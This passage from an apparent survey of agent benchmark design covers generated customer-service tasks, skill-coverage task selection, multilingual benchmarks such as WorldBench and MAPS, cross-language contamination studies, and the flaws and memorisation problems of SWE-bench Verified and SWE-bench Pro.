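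Agents may also skip lookups in the reference solution, since lookups aren't scored. Keren and colleagues therefore compared the shortest successful run for each task, or the reference sequence if no agent had passed. Edit distance between the airline tasks still rose by 60%, but the telecom tasks produced 102 different sequences, fewer than the 107 from the original tasks.

### Why did the scores fall?

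Keren and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 on the original tasks to 0.28–0.61 on the generated ones. The comparison is uneven, because 0.28 is the share of airline tasks that it passed in all three of three attempts, while the other figures are for single attempts. The single-attempt scores still show a large fall:

| Model playing the customer | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
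|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% to 34% | 88% to 44% | 90% to 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% to 56% | 87% to 55% | 94% to 61% |

The generated tasks were also longer and had more difficult customers. Either change alone could lower the scores, so the lower scores aren't enough to conclude that the agent had mastered a few common sequences and failed on unfamiliar ones.

Comparing the easy and hard versions of the generated tasks helps separate these effects, because both versions use the same tool sequences. For two agents on airline and retail tasks, success rates were 36 to 55% lower on the versions that Gemini had made harder. With the same simulated customer, Gemini-3-Flash's success rate fell by a total of 53% on airline tasks and 50% on retail tasks, so the hardening alone could explain most or all of that fall.

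A smaller experiment points the same way. Keren and colleagues applied TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps.

| Agent | Original tasks | Generated, easy | Generated, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

Without hardening, the new sequences didn't noticeably lower any agent's score, and DeepSeek-3.1 did far better on them than on the original tasks. This is weak evidence about coverage, because each agent ran only once on 24 original tasks, and unusually clear instructions may have offset the difficulty of unfamiliar sequences. A better test would harden the original tasks in the same way, then compare old and new sequences of similar length, with and without hardening.

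The AppWorld results also show that harder tasks don't necessarily distinguish better between agents. The four agents' scores span 46 points on the original tasks, mostly because of DeepSeek-3.1, but only 10 points on the hardened ones. With 50 tasks and a standard error of about 7 points for each score, a 10-point spread is too small to rank the agents.

### AgenticDataBench: always add the task with the most new skills

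Coverage can also help people choose among tasks they have already collected. For *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 30 experts at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group spent more than 600 hours collecting 600 data analysis tasks from its business. Many of the tasks repeated the same operations on different data. A language model labelled each task using a list of 433 skills, such as handling missing data. The researchers had derived the list from 6,510 solutions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

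A greedy algorithm then chose the tasks, repeatedly picking the one that added the most skills not yet covered. Suppose task A involves loading, cleaning, merging and plotting data. Task B replaces the plot with a forecast, and task C involves only parsing text and running a statistical test. After picking A, the algorithm would pick C next, because C adds two new skills and B adds only one, even though B involves more skills overall. It would never pick an exact copy of A, which would add no new skills.

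Finding the best set of a given size quickly becomes impractical as the pool grows, but the greedy method is guaranteed to cover at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, as many skills as the best set of the same size. Sun and colleagues ran it until it had covered every skill in the pool. Experts then refined the result into 102 tasks from business practice.

Those tasks cover 155 of the 433 skills, because the rest are missing from the pool. The team generated 242 more tasks from public datasets to cover the missing skills. The greedy rule also allows considerable overlap, because it can select a task that repeats 15 covered skills and adds only one new one. The 102 tasks involve at least 13 skills each on average, so each of the 155 skills appears in at least eight tasks on average. That repetition helps measure how well an agent performs a skill, but it also means that the 102 tasks aren't independent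 tests.

### Should people or models write the tasks?

Generating tasks is cheap if nobody checks each one, but most of the saving disappears once experts have to verify them. τᶜ-Bench cost $725 for 278 tasks, about $2.60 each, excluding the researchers' time and the cost of building the three mock companies, which already existed. For AgenticDataBench, eight experts spent 960 hours checking the 242 generated tasks and writing their solutions and scoring methods, about four hours per task. Collecting the real business tasks had taken about six hours per task the team kept.

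Tasks written by people can still be faulty, though. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 original airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks gave the customer too little detail. In one, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. Other tasks had reference solutions that broke the company's own policy. Correcting the airline tasks raised GPT-5's score from 45% to 79% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51% to 72%, which moved GPT-5 from last to first among the three models they tested. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as faulty. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the successor to τ²-Bench, includes fixes from Amazon and other outside contributors.

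The simulated customer is another source of error. Barres and colleagues found customer mistakes in 40% of the retail conversations they checked, but in only 16% of the telecom ones, where the customer's tools limit what it can plausibly report.

The test results for TASTE's automatic check overstate its reliability. Keren and colleagues tested it on original tasks that they had classed as valid or faulty from the corrections. For retail, 97% of the tasks that passed were valid, but only 9 of the 86 tasks tested were faulty, and the published rates imply that two of those nine passed. If half of a new batch were faulty and the check passed valid and faulty tasks at the same rates as before, about a fifth of the tasks that passed would be faulty.

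The evidence for the finished set is better. Agents solved 263 of the 278 generated tasks at least once, which proves that those goals are reachable. The researchers read the other 15 and found them all valid. A task with a reachable goal can still be unfair if another reasonable outcome would be marked wrong, as with the two credit cards. People agreed with the answers to 87 of 100 generated web tasks in *GTA* (2026), so about one in eight of its tasks may have a wrong or unclear answer.

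Realism may be the larger weakness of generated tasks. People rated the realism of *GTA*'s tasks at 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 3, below two other sets of web tasks (1.68 and 1.98). The difference is uncertain because they rated only 20 tasks from each set, but the repeated requests in TASTE's retail story show how a generated task can be unrealistic. Generating many tasks doesn't guarantee variety either, since AgentMercury contains many nearly identical ones.

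Model ratings of the tasks don't settle these questions. *AutoSciBench* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to generate benchmarks for scientific agents, and both models rated the generated benchmarks above human-curated ones. Their agreement makes it less likely that one model was favouring its own work, but the two could share a bias towards model-written text. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), model ratings of 50 generated customer-service tasks correlated with one person's ratings at 0.32 to 0.67, which is too weak to replace human review.

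A generated benchmark can also favour the model that wrote it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), models wrote and graded translation tests, and each model ranked itself first. Asking for more diverse tests did not remove the bias. τᶜ-Bench grades with a database, which rules out biased grading, but Gemini models wrote all of its tasks, checked them and made them harder. The solvability check removes tasks that Gemini-3-Flash can't solve even with hints, which could favour that model.

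The results show no clear sign of such an advantage. With Gemini-3-Flash playing the customer, the Gemini-3-Flash agent fell from joint first on the original airline tasks to fourth of six on the generated ones. The choice of customer mattered more. On the generated airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini-3-Flash by 49% to 34% when Gemini-3-Flash played the customer. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini-3-Flash won by 56% to 34%. On the original tasks, Gemini-3-Flash was ahead with either customer.

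Sampling and selecting the sequences is the cheapest part of TASTE, at about $10 per company, and may be the most useful part for a hand-curated set. A team could compare the selected sequences with its existing tasks and have people write realistic stories only for the missing procedures.

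## WorldBench: covering languages without translating the tasks

A set of tasks can cover many topics and tool sequences and still test agents in only one language. A team that wants more languages can translate its tasks or have people write new ones in each language. Translation is more common. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 242 datasets, mainly questions and texts for testing language models. Counting each language in a dataset separately, 56% of the versions were translated from English and 36% were written by people in the language itself.

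### Two hundred tasks for each of eight settings

*WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work in eight locales, with 200 tasks in each. A locale is a language together with a place and its conventions. English has two locales, the US and the UK, while Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German and Chinese have one each.

Every task belongs to a persona, an invented user with a job and a home. Amélie, for example, coordinates a home-care association in Lyon. She asks the agent to check a colleague's mileage claim, update a reimbursement spreadsheet and email the treasurer the amount. The agent gets the files it needs and 15 to 20 distractors, such as outdated copies of the same documents. To succeed, it has to make the requested changes and leave every other existing file unchanged.

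In each setting, contributors wrote 20 personas and 80 tasks. An automated pipeline used these as examples to generate 30 more personas and 150 to 180 more tasks directly in the local language. Forty annotators per setting, all born and living in the country, then judged whether the tasks suited the persona, fitted local laws and organisations, and could be solved from the files. Most candidate tasks had one annotator, and a quarter had two. After revisions and removals, 200 tasks remained, so at least 120 of them (60%) came from the pipeline.

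### Balancing sets that share no tasks

An Italian task in WorldBench has no English counterpart. To keep the settings comparable, Ranaldi and colleagues matched them as wholes on four properties.

| Property | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Topic family | Six families, such as finance, scheduling, and travel and expenses |
| Application type | Spreadsheets, documents, email, calendars and others |
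| Evaluation function | How the result is checked: 41% of checks look for required text in a file, 18% for a value in a spreadsheet cell |
| Length of reference solution | Two to five steps, with a mean of 3.3 |

Success rates fall sharply as tasks get longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 60.6% of two-step tasks, 52.1% of three-step tasks, 43.6% of four-step tasks and 35.1% of five-step tasks, a loss of 8.5 points per step. If one language's tasks were a step longer on average, that alone could look like a serious weakness in the language. These figures may be smoothed estimates, because success falls by almost the same amount at every step for all nine models in this analysis, and separate groups of tasks rarely give such regular results.

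Settings matched on each property separately can still differ in how the properties combine. Two settings could have equal numbers of five-step tasks and equal numbers of email tasks, but the five-step tasks might be the email tasks in only one of them. The four properties also leave out how closely the distractors resemble the right file. Editing a similarly named file was the most common error in the 400 failed attempts that Ranaldi and colleagues read, at 24.6%.

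### English ahead, Chinese usually last

The table gives the share of tasks on which four of the models met both conditions for success.

| Setting | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (US) | 58.4% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 13.8% |
| English (UK) | 56.8% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 13.3% |
| Spanish | 49.9% | 48.9% | 47.0% | 10.7% |
| Italian | 49.1% | 48.1% | 46.5% | 10.0% |
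| French | 47.7% | 46.9% | 45.5% | 9.8% |
| Portuguese | 46.9% | 45.7% | 44.5% | 11.1% |
| German | 46.2% | 47.7% | 45.5% | 10.3% |
| Chinese | 38.6% | 38.8% | 43.5% | 13.8% |

Nine of the ten models in the paper's table of results by language did worst in Chinese. The exception, Qwen-3-4B, did as well in Chinese as in US English, although the paper's introduction puts Chinese last for every model.

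With 200 tasks in each setting and success rates near 50%, the gap between two settings has a standard error of 5 points if the tasks are independent. Gemini's 20-point gap between US English and Chinese is far too large to be chance, while its 9-point gap between US English and Italian is borderline. The true standard errors are probably larger, because each persona has about four tasks, and results on tasks that share a persona may be correlated.

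More tasks would reduce the chance error but would not show what causes a gap between settings. Ranaldi and colleagues warn that such a gap may reflect a combination of skill in following instructions in the language, local document conventions, cultural knowledge and leftover differences between the tasks. They therefore advise against treating it as the effect of language alone.

Their reading of the failed attempts suggests that conventions matter most. In 21.4% of the non-English failures, compared with 6.8% of the English ones, the agent had followed the conventions of the wrong place, for example by writing an American date in an Italian file. Amélie's treasurer needs 42,56 euros, with a decimal comma, so an agent that writes 42.56 fails even though its arithmetic is right. Applying these shares to Gemini's failure rates would explain about three-quarters of its 11-point gap between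 English and the other languages, though this estimate is rough because the shares come from all the models together. A user would still want the agent to get the comma right, but understanding French better wouldn't necessarily fix the mistake.

The two English settings have different tasks but nearly the same language, so comparing them partly checks for leftover differences in difficulty. Each model's scores in the two settings were within 2 points of each other. This is encouraging, but the close agreement is partly luck, because chance alone would usually separate scores on two sets of 200 tasks by more than 2 points.

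Comparing models within one language avoids the problem, because they all attempt the same tasks. Gemini beat Qwen-3-32B by 2.4 points in US English but trailed it by 4.9 in Chinese. Harder Chinese tasks would lower both scores but wouldn't normally reverse their order, so the reversal suggests that Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, handles Chinese better than Gemini does. But if the two models' results on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the shift of 7.3 points is only about one and a half standard errors.

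### MAPS: the same tasks in twelve languages

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, translates 805 tasks from four existing benchmarks into 11 languages and keeps the English originals. The tasks cover general assistant questions from GAIA, software bugs from SWE-bench, mathematics, and resistance to malicious instructions. Google Translate produced a draft translation of each instruction, and a language model improved it. The documents, code and tools stayed in English, because many people give instructions in their own language to systems that run in English.

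On the GAIA questions, the agent's accuracy was 47.4% in English and averaged 35.8% in the other languages. Malicious instructions succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% in the other languages. Scores for mathematics and software hardly changed, probably because much of those tasks consists of equations and code, which are the same in every version.

Hofman and colleagues also translated the GAIA questions back into English before giving them to the agent. This raised accuracy to 42%, about half of the loss. They attribute the remaining gap to the agent's reasoning across languages, but it could also come from meaning lost in the first translation, which translating back can't restore. Native speakers had checked a quarter of the MAPS translations and judged 94.2% of those answerable, so translation errors seemed to be a small part of the problem.

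*GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026), a later audit, found a much larger effect. Linguists reviewed the 165 GAIA tasks in five of the languages and edited between 81% and 100% of them, depending on the language. Even an answerable question can have a faulty answer key. In one task, the correct answer was CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba, but the Arabic key used the word for a lion cub. A German chess task expected the English notation Rd5, so an agent that correctly answered Td5 would fail.

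| Model | English | Five other languages, machine translation | Five other languages, after audit | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 38.9% | 58.3% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% | 62.5% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 38.8% | 60.0% | 52% |

The audit therefore removed between half and 70% of the apparent language gap. Some of the gain may come from changes to the tasks. For instance, the linguists took a question about returning bottles on an American road trip and set it in South Korea, with Korean routes, metric units and a local recycling scheme. This made the question more natural for Korean users, but the Korean and English versions are no longer quite the same task.

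### Tracing a failure back to its cause

Researchers can investigate individual failures when the tasks match across languages. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated 640 phone-assistant tasks into ten languages for *OmnilingualGAIA2*. The seven agents they tested scored between 8.8 and 18.4 points lower outside English, with a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

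For Claude Opus 4.7, the team had AI agents compare failed attempts in other languages with successful English attempts at the same tasks. They attributed 55% of the gap to the tested agent's own mistakes, 35% to translation defects and 10% to faulty scoring. Human annotators agreed with the assigned cause in 128 of 140 cases. Translation would have appeared to be the main cause if the team had looked only at tasks that the model always solved in English and never in the other language, because a broken task causes failure on every attempt, while the agent's own mistakes often occur on only some attempts.

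WorldBench has no English attempt at Amélie's French task. If an agent fails the task, a reader can still find an error such as a misplaced decimal, but can't check whether the same agent would have succeeded in English.

Pairing also makes the gap more precise. If the success rate is close to $p$ in both languages, each set has $n$ tasks, and results on matching tasks have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the gap is

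$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap})=\frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}$$

$\rho$ is 0 for independently written sets. With 200 tasks and a success rate of 50%, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from 5.0 points to 3.5. Independently written sets would need 400 tasks per language to match that.

Translating an agent's whole environment creates more chances for error than translating a question. In *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which has 699 tasks in 23 languages, the same product name may appear in a request, a database and the grader. When Kuang and colleagues translated each piece of text separately in 40 test tasks, eight had mismatched names or other broken references. Reusing one translation for each name, then adding software checks and human review, cut this to one. *SEATauBench* (2026), by contrast, translates the parts of τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks separately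 on purpose, so that researchers can see whether an agent struggles with the conversation or with the tool descriptions.

### A 10-point gap with no difference in language skill

Suppose an agent understands Italian and English equally well. In either language, it passes 80% of tasks where the right file is easy to recognise and 40% of tasks where several files have similar names.

One team writes 100 tasks in each language independently. The English set happens to have 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, so the agent scores 60%. The Italian set has 25 easy tasks and 75 hard ones, so the agent scores 50%. The two sets could still match exactly in topics, applications, checks and solution length.

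Another team translates the 100 English tasks, of which the agent passes 60. In some of the Italian translations, the request and the spreadsheet use different words for the same expense category, and in others the answer key is wrong. These faults make 17 tasks impossible to pass, including 10 that the agent would otherwise have passed, so it scores only 50% in Italian.

The second team can find its problem by reading the ten tasks that the agent passed only in English. The first team doesn't have the same tasks in both languages, but it could ask people in each country to attempt a sample and compare their success rates and times. The two groups might also differ in skill, though, so translating a small part of each set into the other language would be more practical. If the agent did equally well on the Italian tasks in both languages, the Italian set would probably just be harder.

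### Whose topics does a translated set cover?

Even a perfect translation keeps the original choice of topics. *Global MMLU* (2024) found that 28% of the exam questions in MMLU require culturally specific knowledge, such as familiarity with a region or its customs, and that 86.5% of those concern Western culture. Translating them into Hindi adds hardly any Indian subject matter.

*MultiLoKo* (2025) compared locally written questions with translated English ones in 31 languages. A model's score differed by up to 22 points between the two, but the ranking of the 11 models stayed the same. A translated set may therefore be good enough for choosing a model but misleading about which languages the model needs to improve in.

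Evidence that local questions also predict users' opinions better is less certain. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), scores on a Chinese exam set correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of models in Chinese, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that this analysis didn't control for the models' general strength, which could account for part of the difference.

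Local subject matter can be narrow too. According to *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), about one in 37 questions in a widely used set of short factual questions is about when a Colombian municipality was founded, and one contributor wrote them all. Counting countries would make that set look more international than it is. WorldBench limits this risk by spreading each setting's 200 tasks over 50 personas. It also gives every country the same mix of office work, which makes the settings easier to compare but less representative of what people in each country would want help with.

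### WideSearch: answers that must not depend on culture

WideSearch, which has equal numbers of English and Chinese tasks, avoids some of these difficulties because Wong and colleagues require answers that don't depend on geographical, ideological or socio-cultural context. Everyone who asks for Taylor Swift's concerts should get the same table, so one answer key is enough, and graders don't need to know who is asking.

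This rule still allows questions about particular places. "What notice must a tenant in Berlin give?" could have a fixed answer if it also specified a date and a type of contract. But "How much notice do I have to give my landlord?" would break the rule, because the answer depends on where the user lives. People normally ask the second kind of question, and expect an assistant that knows their location to work out the missing details. Unlike WideSearch, WorldBench can measure that ability, because Amélie never tells the agent which decimal mark to use. But WorldBench needs separate files and answer keys for each setting, written or checked by people who know the place.

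### Can a leak in one language raise scores in another?

Training a model on a test's answers in one language can raise its score on the same test in another. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained two small models on translations of three English test sets, then tested them in English. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish version and to 68.1% after the Korean one. European translations generally raised MMLU scores more than Asian ones. On MathQA, which tests mathematics, training on the French version raised Llama 3 8B's score from 42.0% to 95.1%. Results on the third set, of science questions, were mixed, and some translations lowered the score.

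*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) found a similar effect with Arabic. After training on Arabic versions of the MMLU test questions, all four models improved in English, by 3 to 11 points. Two methods for detecting contamination mostly missed it when applied to the English questions. On a reading test that supplies the relevant passage with each question, the effect was inconsistent, and one model got much worse.

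These experiments exposed models to test questions far more heavily than an accidental leak probably would. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Bloomz, a model whose published training data included the translation test FLORES. Bloomz scored very highly when translating FLORES sentences from major languages into Tamil, but close to zero on English-to-Tamil translation in two other datasets. It had memorised the Tamil sentences, and even a paraphrased source sentence could make it reproduce them. It still got middling scores on FLORES when translating from Bambara, a language it could hardly translate into.

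None of this research tested agents, and an agent that has to change a database can't pass by reciting an answer. Benchmarks like the GAIA part of MAPS are more exposed, because their tasks end in short answers. A leak could also distort the comparison between languages. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, training on the English MMLU questions themselves raised the English score to 98%, while training on any translation raised it much less. If leaks help most in the language that leaked, a leaked English original would raise the English score more than the others and make the agent's language gap look larger than it is.

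WorldBench's settings share no tasks, so a leaked Italian answer key doesn't give away the Chinese answers. A team that translates its tasks has to protect every version, and it can't rely on testing models for contamination afterwards. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing each model's performance on original and paraphrased questions. Their test flagged 45.5% of model-language pairs for the mathematics set MGSM, but only 1.7% for the newer Global MMLU. They caution that paraphrasing software is less reliable in languages with little online text, so a clean result there may only mean that the test was too weak to detect a leak.

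## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: careful checking without wide coverage

Much of the evidence on training contamination in agent evaluations comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real open-source software. Experts checked every task with unusual care, but nearly half come from a single project, and the correct fixes were on the public web before the benchmark existed.

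### Three reviewers for every task

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from 12 Python repositories. A repository stores a project's code and a record of past changes. Each problem began as an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the project's developers later resolved it. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes if it satisfies the hidden tests that came with the developers' own fix and doesn't break anything that already worked.

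The developers wrote the hidden tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other good fixes. For example, one issue is about the software ignoring a setting called "copy". The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent never sees.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review meant to remove such tasks. Ninety-three developers examined 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received even one rating of 2 or more. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 539. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour and chose the rest at random, but only 45 of the 500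 are that long, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

Reviewers checked each of 1,699 tasks three times, for a total of about 5,100 reviews, or ten for every task in the final set. These reviews evidently removed many unfair tasks. GPT-4o's score doubled from 16% to 33.2%, and agents' scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from a larger share of easy tasks.

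### Nearly half the tasks come from Django

Nobody set a quota for each repository. The counts for the three largest come from *SERA* (2026), a paper about training coding agents.

| Repository | Purpose | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Building websites | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | Algebra | 75 | 15.0% |
| Sphinx | Writing documentation | 44 | 8.8% |
| Nine others | Various | 150 | 30.0% |

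In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) note that the five smallest repositories together have only about 8% of the tasks. They also note that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier and that 87% are bug fixes, with few requests for new features.

The review made the concentration worse. Django supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, or 37%, by Epoch AI's count. A random sample of 500 tasks would include about 185 from Django, and chance would rarely add more than 20. SWE-bench Verified has 231, so Django's tasks probably passed the review more often than the others, and reviewing tasks one at a time did not prevent this.

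A 10-point improvement on Django tasks alone raises the overall SWE-bench Verified score by 4.6 points, while the same improvement on all five of the smallest repositories raises it by only 0.8. The score is also a less precise guide to performance on other software than its 500 tasks suggest. If results within a repository had a correlation of 0.02, the 500 tasks would provide about as much information as 140 independent tasks, according to the formula for effective sample size, adjusted for repositories of unequal size.

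Familiarity with one repository can help on all its tasks. An agent that knows Django can guess which folder holds the code for database fields, how its developers name things and how to run their tests, even if it has never seen the issue. *SERA* trained a model on 8,000 records of another model working on Django's code, none of them based on the benchmark's issues. The trained model solved 52.2% of the Django tasks, about as many as the much larger model that had produced the records (51.2%). Models trained on general code didn't reach that level even with 16,000 records. The same method worked less well for Sphinx, where the trained model scored 37.1% and the larger one 43.5%.

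Leaked fixes may also partly explain the Django result. The researchers took copies of the code from five dates spread over the period the test tasks cover, so the later copies would already have contained the fixes for earlier tasks.

### Why OpenAI dropped the set

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons for no longer reporting scores.

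At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. For example, a patch could pass one task only by creating a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. One SymPy task, for example, describes one bug but tests the fixes for three. The other seven had various problems.

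The 82 tasks are 16% of the whole set. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362, which o3 consistently passed, so their tests evidently accept at least some model-written patches. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5 to 10% of the set was faulty, after reading 40 of the tasks that none of five leading agents could solve. Both estimates depend on how much an engineer should be expected to infer from a vague issue.

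Faulty tasks could also explain scores that seem to show the limits of the models. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If none of the 82 faulty tasks could be solved, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the slowdown would be weak evidence about the models' limits.

Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that about one in five patches that passed SWE-bench's tests was wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that stricter tests changed 11 positions on the Verified leaderboard. Even a patch that works may not be good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed patches that had passed and would have rejected many of them.

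### How OpenAI probed for contamination

OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably trained on the public code behind the benchmark. It became more concerned when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. One Django task requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. Faulty tests therefore favour a model that has memorised the original fix, because it can meet unstated requirements.

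To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the issue, the tests and the original fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each answer. Another model graded how much each answer revealed beyond what GPT-5 had supplied. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given away hints, and staff read the examples they published.

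All three models reproduced the original fix or details of the issue for some tasks. Given only the number of a Django task, Gemini produced most of the task's description and the exact code change. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

The probe shows that these models had trained on at least some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks that each model recalled. A model may also recall a fix after 15 turns of questioning but not use it when working as an agent, or recall the fix to an easy bug that it would have solved anyway. The 31 surprising successes, equal to 6.2 points, don't measure the inflation either, because some may have been good guesses and memory could also have helped with tasks that had no faults.

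### Do models remember the tasks or the projects?

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) compared tasks from the benchmark's repositories with tasks from other repositories. They gave ten models an issue and the name of its repository, but no code, and asked which file needed fixing. A model that had never seen the project would have little information to answer from, unless the issue mentioned the file.

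| Source of the issues | Issues | Average accuracy of ten models | Accuracy of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 76% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 64% | 69% |
| Same repositories, mostly newer issues | 217 | 50% | 59% |
| Seven other popular repositories | 245 | 50% | 55% |

Leaving out issues that mentioned a file path or imported code lowered all the averages, but Verified still had the highest at 58.5%, compared with 39.0% for newer issues and 37.4% for other repositories.

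Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized both the specific tasks and the benchmark's repositories. Their figures support the first claim better. If familiarity with the repositories were the main advantage, the models should also have done better on newer issues from the same projects than on projects outside the benchmark, such as NumPy and pandas, but on average they did not. This fits with the *SERA* experiment if models are about equally familiar with all popular Python projects. Familiarity would then matter most when someone uses a SWE-bench score to predict how an agent will perform on a company's private code.

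The comparison is imperfect because newer issues may be harder and developers may have moved files since the models were trained. It also tests only one step of the work. In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that needed fixing and asked models to write them. On Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude Opus 4's answers matched the original fix, compared with 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on other repositories.

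*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) found a much wider gap. Given only the issue, two Claude models named every file that needed changing for 63 to 65% of Verified tasks, but for only 8 to 19% of tasks from other collections. Part of this gap probably exists because fixes in the other collections involve more files. When naming one correct file was enough, the models succeeded on 71 to 73% of Verified tasks and 30 to 45% of the others.

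None of these tests measures the effect on an agent's score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer by disguising the repositories. Their software renames files, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also rewords the issue, and reorders and rewrites some of the code without changing what the program does. On the full set, the disguise lowered three models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the issue had little or no effect.

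Most of the agents' extra work was navigating the codebase. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 steps with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, and wrote the same patch both times.

The range of 6 to 14 points is the best available estimate of what familiarity adds, but it combines memory of the tasks with knowledge of the projects. It may also be too high, because clear names help any programmer and the replacements could be confusing. Chen and colleagues checked for this with 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. But the model had lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and the same loss here would be only four or five tasks, which a check this small could easily have missed.

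### SWE-bench Pro: limits on each repository and private code

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had built it to be harder, broader and better protected against leaks (Deng, Da et al., 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories, with at most about 100 from each.

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
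| Public | 731 | 11 | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Scale AI only |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Scale AI only, but it publishes scores |

The public part of SWE-bench Pro has one repository fewer than Verified, but its tasks are spread much more evenly, and no repository can supply more than about 14% of them. With the same correlation of 0.02 within repositories, the 731 tasks would be equivalent to roughly 300 independent ones, about twice the equivalent number for Verified's 500 tasks.

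Deng and colleagues tried to prevent training contamination in two ways. For the public and held-out parts, they chose code with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. They expected these licences to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code, though a licence can't stop a company from downloading it. For the commercial part, they bought private code from start-ups.

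To prevent unfair tests in SWE-bench Pro, people also added a list of requirements to each task, along with any function names that the tests expected. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

GPT-5 solved only 15.7% of the commercial tasks, about ten points lower than its score on the public ones. Deng and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of business software, though leaks could explain some of it. The public scores also depend heavily on test conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% with a spending limit of $2 per task and 42.7% in the main results, where no limit is reported.

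### About 30% of Pro's tasks are broken

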